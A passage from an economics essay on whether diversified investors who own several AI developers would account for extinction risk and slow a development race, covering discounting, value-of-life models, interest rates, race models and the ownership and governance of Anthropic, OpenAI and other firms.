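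### Disasters that are near and global

Discounting matters much less if the disaster is close. If the $1 trillion of damage were five years away, the same fund would pay up to $9.1 billion to prevent it at a 2% rate and $7.1 billion at 7%. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years can therefore ignore most of this objection.

The geographic gap also shrinks, and may reverse, for some AI disasters. North America and Europe account for 66% of the revenues in Tallarita's sample but only 51% of world output. If a cyberattack or a financial crisis did most of its damage in those economies, the funds would bear more than their share of the losses. An engineered pandemic might instead kill the most people where hospitals are scarce and index funds own little.

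An investment portfolio does not count losses to households or loss of life, however close the disaster is. Martin and Pindyck (2019) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that some catastrophes kill many people but cause little or no drop in what the survivors can consume. Their example is the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which had little effect on economic output.

Economists compare deaths with lost income using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from choices such as how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. Estimates average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With that figure and moderate risk aversion, a disaster that killed 5% of people at random and left everyone else as rich as before would be as bad as a 26% cut in everybody's consumption, but a stock portfolio would lose only 5% if profits fell in line with the number of customers.

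Share prices react to a recoverable catastrophe. Acharya et al. (2024), in *Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic*, studied how the market responded to news about vaccine trials during 2020 and estimated that ending the Covid-19 pandemic would have been worth between 5% and 15% of total wealth, depending on how long people expected it to last. This suggests that diversified owners had a strong financial interest in preventing the pandemic, even though share prices leave out most of what the dead and their families lost.

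Adding up dollar losses can also mislead when the losses are very large. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which a disaster will halve everyone's future consumption. People would give up 33% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If a second disaster of the same size is also coming, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because each remaining dollar will matter more to them. A fund that prices each risk separately would miss this increase. Even so, if preventing each disaster cost 35% of consumption, people would do best to prevent only one.

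### Extinction as a total loss of assets

In a terminal catastrophe, a portfolio can lose no more than everything in it. This makes extinction look surprisingly cheap. Suppose an AI project would raise the value of every portfolio by 50% if it went well, but had a probability *p* of killing everyone. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average result, compares the portfolio's present value *V* with its expected value if the project goes ahead:

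(1 − *p*) × 1.5*V* > *V*

1 − *p* > 2/3

*p* < 1/3

The investor would accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. The limit would be one in two if the project doubled the portfolio, and nine in ten if it increased the portfolio tenfold.

The result is just as strange for small gains. Suppose an early release would gain a developer $10 billion and have no other effect on share prices unless it killed everyone. An owner of all the world's listed companies, which are worth $125 trillion, should accept the release if the chance of extinction is below one in 12,500. At that threshold, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 640,000, so the owner would in effect be valuing each life at about $15,600.

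American regulators value each prevented death at nearly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Martin and Pindyck warn that such figures come from small risks to individuals and overstate what society would pay when a disaster threatens a large part of the population. But even 1% of the regulators' figure is more than six times the value used in the owner's calculation.

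No sensible pension trustee would take the one-in-three gamble. The obvious reason to refuse is that the fund's members could die, and the portfolio's value doesn't include that loss. A trustee who refused for that reason would be serving the members' welfare, as Hart and Zingales recommend, rather than maximizing their wealth.

### What people would accept for themselves

A person who wants to stay alive would demand better odds, even without caring about anyone else. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept when people value both life and consumption. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, which is about six times their annual consumption of about $40,000.

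In the model, a person who consumes *c* in a year has this much well-being:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log *c*. Death counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes a year of life worth six times today's consumption. A person should accept the AI project if the well-being it would bring, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds today's well-being.

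If γ = 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, the constant *ū* must be 7, which makes today's well-being 7 − 1, or 6. A 50% rise in consumption raises well-being only to 7 − 1/1.5, or about 6.33. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/6.33, or 5.3%. The table applies the same method to other gains, assuming everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage as portfolios.

| Gain if the project goes well | Portfolio value only | Value of life, no risk aversion (γ = 0) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
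| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Ten times today's level | 90% | 60% | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

For a 50% gain, most of the difference between the investor and the person comes from the value of life. Risk aversion matters more when the gain is huge. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth cannot justify a large chance of extinction. Jones's own limits on that chance are lower still, at 7.1% and 2.6%, because in that version of the model people would get 2% richer every year without AI and so have more to lose.

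People who own few shares might see their consumption rise by much less than 50% in a boom, though they would face the same danger. With γ at 2, someone who expected a 10% gain would accept a risk of 1.5%, less than a third of what someone who expected a 50% gain would accept.

Rich people should accept a smaller risk of death than poor people for the same proportional gain, because extra money benefits them less and they have as much life to lose. With γ at 2, someone who consumes twice the American average should accept a risk of about 2.5% for a 50% gain, while someone who consumes half the average should accept nearly 12%. Wealthy shareholders would then have more reason than most people to oppose the gamble, if they considered their own lives as well as their investments.

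Jones also asks how long a society should keep using a dangerous technology. In one scenario, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. At first, the expected loss of life from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. The risk-neutral investor would accept the same chance of extinction for a 50% gain. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

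If the annual chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the loss starts at 12% and already exceeds the gain, so people should not use the technology. Jones says both probabilities are invented. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by more than a factor of two, so the model cannot show whether people should go ahead.

Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth would. When AI only speeds growth to 10% a year, Jones finds an acceptable one-time extinction risk of 4.9% with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in one scenario where AI also halves the death rate. So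 a developer that expects its models to cure most diseases has a far better argument for taking risks than one that expects only to raise profits.

Two of Jones's simplifications probably make the limits too high. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many think extinction would be worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which proposals for a slowdown recommend. Suppose a delay would permanently reduce the value of every portfolio by 2%. A risk-neutral investor would agree to it only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least about two percentage points. A person who would lose 2% of their consumption, and who values life as Jones assumes, would agree if it cut the chance by a third of a percentage point.

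### Whether market prices reflect the danger

These calculations would be easier if investors could infer the chance of disaster from market prices. The best candidate is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this rate should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who doubt they will live to spend the money. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

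In the simplest standard model, the relationship is roughly:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of extinction

With γ at 2, a 1% annual chance of extinction raises the interest rate by one percentage point, and so does an extra half a percentage point of expected growth. A rise in the rate could therefore be evidence that investors expect something dramatic from AI, but it wouldn't show whether they expect growth or extinction.

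Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries to test whether higher expected growth raises long-term real rates, and found that it does. In the first version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

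The low rates are weaker evidence about extinction risk than about growth. Safe transformative AI is defined here as AI that would raise economic growth to more than 30% a year. In the simple model, a rise from 2% to 30% would add 56 percentage points to the interest rate, which nobody could overlook. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction, or about 3% over 30 years, would add only a tenth of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in the bond market would hide.

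The marginalrevolution.com post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The effect on interest rates does seem to depend on the kind of growth. If AI mainly lengthened people's lives, they might save more to pay for the extra years, and rates could fall. People who fear extinction might not borrow much, because they may plan mainly for the case in which they survive and have to repay the money.

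*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that beliefs about AI should affect even the prices of US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to the technology. Bond prices are more useful than AI companies' share prices for gauging those beliefs because they do not depend on which developer wins.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that safe AI would increase future profits but also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today, while the prospect of extinction would lower share prices, so the net effect could go either way. Suppose the project with the 50% gain also had a 10% chance of killing everyone. If investors were risk-neutral and had not expected the project at all, share prices would rise by 35% when they learned of it and its risk. A large rise in a developer's share price is therefore not evidence that investors think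 the developer is safe.

Betting on extinction is also nearly impossible. An investor who thinks the market underestimates the chance of a crash can buy options that pay out if one happens, which pushes up the price of those options. Nobody could collect on a similar bet about human extinction. An investor could bet that long-term interest rates will rise, but would profit only if other people came to share the fear, or rates rose for another reason, while there was still time to spend the money. Most people who know something alarming about an AI system would find it hard to profit from that knowledge, so prices may never reflect it.

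Even for recoverable disasters, estimates from market prices differ from those based on history. Martin and Pindyck report that stock option prices imply economic shocks that are more frequent but smaller than the historical record suggests. The record is also limited, since many of its worst cases come from two world wars and the Great Depression. It cannot include an extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. A fund that estimates its risks from past returns will therefore give a terminal catastrophe no weight unless someone adds it separately, using evidence about the AI systems themselves.

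## Whether common owners would slow a race between AI developers

A pension fund could fully account for the risk of extinction and still have no say in how fast anyone builds AI. Developers decide that, and each may rush even if all of their leaders fear a catastrophe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this can happen. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which threatens its rivals' positions, so they spend less too. This may continue until winning is barely worthwhile. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

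An investor with the same stake in every developer would not mind which of them won. Whether such an investor would slow the race depends on how much of the developers' rush comes from wanting to beat each other.

### What a month of delay costs a developer

Gan tries to quantify this. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. At that pace, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all three.

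Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also means more months of living with dangerous models. Gan calls the net benefit "the value of a month". If that value is 1%, one more month of delay multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.01.

If all three developers slow down together, the only cost they count is that their profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each month of delay costs 0.25% of the value of those profits, so they should accept another month whenever it is worth at least that much.

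A developer deciding alone needs a much larger benefit to justify waiting, because it accounts for only a third of the industry's danger and its own delay brings only a third of the benefit of an industry-wide delay. To recover the 0.25% it loses by waiting a month, it needs a month's delay across the industry to be worth 0.75%, and the extra 0.50% is the hazard externality.

A developer that delays also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the industry. In Gan's example, the prize is worth three times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. Each has a 33.3% chance of winning, so it expects its own business plus a third of the prize, which together are worth two businesses. Arriving a month late lowers its chance to about 31.7%, which costs it 5% of the value of one business, or 2.5% of everything it expects. To make up for this loss, a month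 has to be worth another 7.5%, because the developer's own delay brings only a third of the benefit.

The full hurdle is therefore 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Gan's general formula is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *V* is the value of a month, *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

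The table shows the results when one or both of the extra pressures disappear. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other results are Gan's own.

| Case | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
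| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would use 50% of their computing power for research, so the model can't show that the contest is this strong in reality. It does show that discounting and the hazard externality alone cannot explain such a fast race if the danger is as high as 75%.

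If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and a common pace lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. Gan divides the gap in two ways, and in this case the hazard externality accounts for more of it on average than the contest does. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have reported median risks of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff. If the full-speed risk were 5%, scaling down Gan's numbers suggests that even a single decision-maker for all three developers would lengthen the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

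### One owner for every developer

The common pace in the last row maximizes the three developers' total expected value. An investor with equal stakes in all three, and full control over them, would presumably choose the same pace. This is an inference, because Gan never discusses common ownership, in which the same investor holds shares in competing companies. A "common share" in the paper is a share of computing power.

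That investor would accept a 6% chance of catastrophe because Gan's calculation counts only losses to the developers' own value. It also leaves out the benefits to their customers. A universal owner would lose the rest of its portfolio in a terminal catastrophe, which is a reason to go slower still, but going slower would make its other companies wait longer for better AI. An impatient owner would reduce the risk much less. If the common pace could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

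Real investors seldom have equal stakes and full control. Economists describe partial common ownership by the weight a company puts on its rivals' profits. With a weight of 0.4, its managers would give up 40 cents of their own company's profit to let a rival earn another dollar. Extending Gan's formula to three developers that each put a weight *w* on the other two gives

hurdle = 3 × [0.25% + 2.5% × (1 − *w*)] / (1 + 2*w*)

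The prize matters less to the owners as *w* rises, because they recover part of whatever their developer loses to a rival. They also have more to lose in a catastrophe. A weight of 0.42 lowers the hurdle to 2.75%, which corresponds to a 33% chance of catastrophe in the table. A weight of 0.83 lowers the hurdle to 0.75% and the chance to 12%. So incomplete common ownership could help a great deal, provided that managers did what was best for the owners' portfolios.

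An older model supports the same inference. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a promise by developers to donate part of any enormous profits. They used a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a leader takes fewer precautions the worse it considers losing. For example, a leader might have a head start equal to a fifth of the speed it would give up for full safety. If it regards a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster, it chooses precautions that give only a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. At 40% as bad, the chance rises to 50%, and at 20% as bad, the leader chooses full safety.

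Bova and colleagues do not discuss shareholders, but someone who owned both companies would mind less if one lost to the other, just as the promised donations make losing less bad for a company. But the promise would bind the companies, while common owners would still have to persuade managers whose pay and reputation might depend on winning.

### When a shared danger restrains the competitors

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger, however large, might have no effect on the race by itself, without pressure from investors. The model has two competitors, which Tan takes to be the United States and China. Each decides whether to deploy a powerful AI system first or let the other do so.

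Suppose deployment costs 40, has an 80% chance of going well, and gives the first to deploy the entire prize if it does. A catastrophe would cost each side 400, so each has an expected loss of 80 from catastrophe, whoever deploys. With a prize of 100, the first to deploy has expected winnings of 80, which leaves an expected net loss of 40 after the catastrophe risk and the cost of deployment. The other side expects to lose 80, so both would rather be first even though the first expects to lose. This happens for any prize between 50 and 150, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each side 4,000, the first to deploy would expect a net gain only from a prize above 1,050, but the competitors would still rush for any prize above 50.

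Tan compares this with a planner who adds up both sides' results, and so counts the catastrophe twice. This planner would therefore wait for a prize of 250. An investor with equal stakes in both competitors would make the same choice, because the planner counts only the two competitors' losses. Splitting the prize equally would also remove the reason to be first.

Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy just as dangerously, so the danger doesn't affect either side's decision. In Gan's model, slowing down removes some of the danger, so a developer still has some incentive to do it, but not enough.

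Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, get nearly the opposite result from Tan. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of safety. A leader that pauses therefore reduces the danger, and can start again if its rival catches up. Both companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, only a slower pace can last, even though each company cares only about its own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

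Common owners may need the least power to make a large difference in that middle range. If each company would slow down as long as it expected the other to, investors with shares in both might bring about a pause by telling both boards that they would support one. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss investors, but they note that companies would slow down more readily if they took some of society's losses into account, and a universal owner would bear some of those losses. They also find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest capabilities, because one can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Investors would therefore need to know what each developer had built but not yet released.

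The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that companies shift resources from safety to speed as more of them join a race. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The three researchers also found that consolidation can improve matters in some circumstances. Common ownership might have part of the effect of a merger, but the companies would keep separate managers, who could still want to beat each other.

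### What airline fares reveal

The best-known evidence on whether common ownership softens competition comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared changes in ownership with changes in fares on the same routes. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher on the average route than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors combined two large sets of airline holdings for reasons that probably had little to do with fares, and they estimated that it raised fares by about half a percent.

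Common ownership could have reduced competition between airlines without anyone telling them to compete less. Azar and colleagues suggest that diversified investors may fail to demand tougher competition and so let managers enjoy a quiet life. An AI developer's managers could find that less attractive if they thought they were about to build the most important technology in history.

In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) doubt that common ownership caused the higher fares. The measure of common ownership combined data on who owned the airlines with each airline's share of traffic on a route. When they substituted false ownership data but kept the true market shares, the link with fares remained. When they did the reverse, the link disappeared. The link also depended on how much control shareholders had over bankrupt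 airlines, and at least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied.

The original authors replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that this test did not hold market shares fixed as intended, because the substitute data were correlated with market shares. The criticism was serious enough that the first estimates should not settle the matter.

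Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used a measure less open to that criticism, with data from 2001 to 2019. Unlike the earlier work, they also took into account that most airline investors own companies in other industries, which can gain when cheaper flights leave customers with more money to spend. In their estimates, a rise of 0.1 in the weight an airline's owners would want it to put on other airlines went with fares about 1.6% higher. The same rise in the weight on companies outside the industry went with fares about 1.4% lower. For BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, they found that the two effects together lowered fares, while common ownership by other shareholders raised them.

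Universal owners also own the companies that buy AI, which weakens the case that they will slow its development. AI could affect far more industries than air travel does, so the gains to those customers could matter more to investors than cheaper flights do. Evidence from airfares doesn't show how investors would weigh such gains against the danger of a catastrophe. It is also a poor guide to how owners affect research, because an airline can quickly reverse a price increase, but a developer that loses its lead may never regain it.

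### Unequal stakes and rivals outside the portfolio

Azar and Vives calculated that the average airline's owners would have wanted it to put a weight of 0.43 on other airlines' profits. If AI developers had similar owners, and managers obeyed them, the extended version of Gan's formula would give a chance of catastrophe of about 33% instead of 75%. But the 0.43 is calculated from shareholdings and an assumption about how voting power affects managers, not from observations of managers giving up profits for a rival.

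Individual airlines also differed widely from the average. At the end of 2014, Delta's shareholdings implied a weight of 0.73 on other airlines, while Allegiant's implied 0.05. The weights can also vary by rival. United's owners would have valued a dollar earned by American at 53 cents, but a dollar earned by Frontier at 10 cents. AI developers with owners like these would not all slow down equally, and the others might speed up to match the least restrained.

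Small investors can also have less influence than their shares suggest. In Azar and Vives's calculation, a shareholder with 51% of the votes has complete control. A founder with a majority of the votes and no shares in rivals would give no weight to those rivals' profits, even if index funds owned most of the company's equity.

Investors who could restrain only one of three developers would reduce the risk much less than if they could restrain all three. When one developer in Gan's model slows to the ideal common pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from slowing all three. The Harris School of Public Policy article says that rivals should also slow down if one company makes a convincing commitment. In Gan's model they do, but not nearly enough, and if the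 prize were smaller they would respond to slight restraint by one developer by speeding up. Hart and Zingales left open what a conscientious company should do about a dirtier rival, and common ownership resolves this only if investors can influence the rival too.

Chinese developers would be the hardest for common owners to slow. Foreigners can own shares in some Chinese technology companies, but these shareholders are unlikely to outvote a government that wants those companies to keep up with American ones. Gan's model has three developers, all in one country, so it does not show how a foreign competitor would respond if they slowed down. Tan models a race between countries, but the countries would need a treaty to share the prize, since no investor owns equal parts of both.

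Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their slower equilibrium, the leading company can pause until either safety or its rival catches up. If so, American investors could support some delay while their developers were ahead, though its length would depend on the size of the lead.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

The developers' leaders have asked for something like the common pace. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, other leaders soon voiced support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. By then, the employees' July statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

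Bueno de Mesquita argues in the Harris School of Public Policy article that self-interest can explain why AI companies call for restraint while spending billions to go faster. A company under pressure to neglect safety may welcome a rule that restrains everyone, because it can then be careful without falling behind.

The agreement that followed contains no such rule. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. As Gan describes it, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

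Gan expects the accord to do little about the race, even if the companies keep their promises. In the model, if the accord led all three developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would also stop serving customers and put the other 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they devoted the same share to safety and kept to a common pace, the chance would be 4%.

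Investors with shares in several of these companies could ask each board to support a legal limit on the speed of development that would apply to every developer. Asking the companies to slow down together without such a law would be riskier, because it might break antitrust rules. Critics of the pacing proposals already say that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Common owners who backed a slowdown would face the same suspicion, because a slower race could let the developers they own charge more, even if it also made the world safer.

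## Who owns and controls the leading AI developers

Common owners can press a board for restraint only if the board depends on their votes, and at most leading AI developers it does not. Diversified investors own large parts of these companies, but founders, a foundation or a trust usually choose the directors.

The table lists ownership and control separately. Anthropic's row shows the company just after its listing in November 2026. OpenAI's row shows it in October 2025, before it raised a large amount of new money. SpaceX's figures date from before 2026, when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and went public. The other rows give approximate figures for 2025.

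| Company | Largest economic stakes | Who controls the votes or the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders roughly 10% together | Co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, but a trust elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% | The foundation |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin roughly 10% together | Page and Brin, with just over half of the votes |
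| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg about 14% | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceX with xAI | Musk about 42% | Musk, with about 79% of the votes |
| Microsoft | Vanguard and BlackRock, each under 10% | Nobody; one vote per share |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos under 10%, then Vanguard and BlackRock | Nobody; one vote per share |

Only at Microsoft and Amazon could dispersed shareholders replace the board against the wishes of a founder or foundation.

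Oil companies, the usual example in writing on universal owners, are also hard for investors to influence. Tallarita studied the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in one of the broadest indices that funds track. Insiders own more than 5% of the shares at companies that make up two thirds of the group's value. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders own more than 20% at companies that make up 94% of the value. He concludes that these insiders can frustrate investors' campaigns. But a 5% stake gives insiders only influence, while five of the seven companies in the table have someone in outright control.

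Leading Chinese developers are no easier for investors to influence. Foreigners can buy shares in Alibaba, but a partnership of its senior managers nominates most of the board. Outside investors own more than half of ByteDance, but its founder's shares reportedly carry extra votes. A state-backed company also owns 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on the subsidiary's board. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund belonging to its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

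### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company between them, but would not affect the special share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote.

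An index fund that buys 5% of the ordinary shares gets about 2.5% of that vote. The prospectus warns that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They would have more influence if the founders fell out, because the special share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote when most of the founders can't agree. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

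The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is empty.

The trust's majority on the board is not guaranteed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat and put the decision to an employee vote. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust could be sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders elect. This probably explains why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together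 can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can accept a delay that would cost shareholders billions. But they also lack a universal owner's financial reason to want a delay. If they restrain Anthropic, it will be because of the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

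Public benefit corporation status protects directors who pursue the company's stated public purpose at some cost to profit, but it gives outsiders little power to make directors pursue it. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, so the people it is meant to benefit cannot sue unless they own shares. At a listed company, the shareholders suing need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

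Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. Any discount was too small to hurt the sale, since the offer price of $83 was above the $70 to $78 range in the preliminary prospectus, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had an ordinary charter.

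Investors have accepted shares with weak voting rights at many other companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks over their first three years. That record makes investors less likely to refuse such shares. It doesn't necessarily show that founder control improves companies, since founders with the most promising businesses can most easily insist on control.

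### The foundation that controls OpenAI

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation, although Microsoft received a slightly larger stake than the foundation did in the October 2025 restructuring. The American Bazaar reported that current and former employees and outside investors got the remaining 47%.

These percentages have since fallen. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon was to provide $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. If the investors paid in full at that valuation, the round alone would have reduced Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 23.5% and the foundation's from 26% to about 22.6%.

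The OpenAI Foundation's duty is to its mission, but its wealth is almost as concentrated as a founder's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the foundation will receive additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The body that is supposed to put safety before profit would therefore receive an extra reward for extreme commercial success. Because it could spend the money on good causes, it might find a risky release easier to justify.

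The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes. OpenAI had limited its first investors to 100 times their money. An investor who had reached that cap would gain nothing from a gamble that might raise the return to 1,000 times, but could still lose money. Without the cap, the gamble may look worthwhile. Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company, so he must have other reasons for speed or caution, perhaps power or reputation.

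### Technology companies as owners of their rivals

In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) argues that large technology companies buy stakes in AI developers as a hedge in case their own AI work falls behind. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

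Their shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but they can still affect how the owners run their own businesses. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so when it loses a dollar of profit to Anthropic, it recovers about 13 cents in the value of its shares. That should make Google compete slightly less hard against Anthropic. But the weight this puts on Anthropic's profit, about 0.13, is small compared with the 0.43 that Azar and Vives calculated for the average airline's owners, and Anthropic has no matching stake in Google.

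These investments also give index funds an indirect share in the developers. A fund with 5% of Amazon and 5% of Alphabet owns about 1.4% of Anthropic through those companies. The fund has no say over that share, because neither Amazon nor Google can vote its stake in Anthropic on general matters.

Contracts may give technology companies more influence over AI developers than shares do. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models. Zinner notes that suppliers also have rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though he points out that this does not show that anyone has used those rights to apply pressure. Index investors who wanted to slow the developers could ask Amazon and Microsoft, where their votes count, to attach safety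 conditions to such contracts. But both companies earn more when the developers use more computing power, and Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI in 2023 helped restore Altman after the board fired him.

### What a concentrated owner risks

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company cannot pay its debts, they lose their investment but do not owe the rest. This rewards owners for taking some risks that a diversified investor would refuse.

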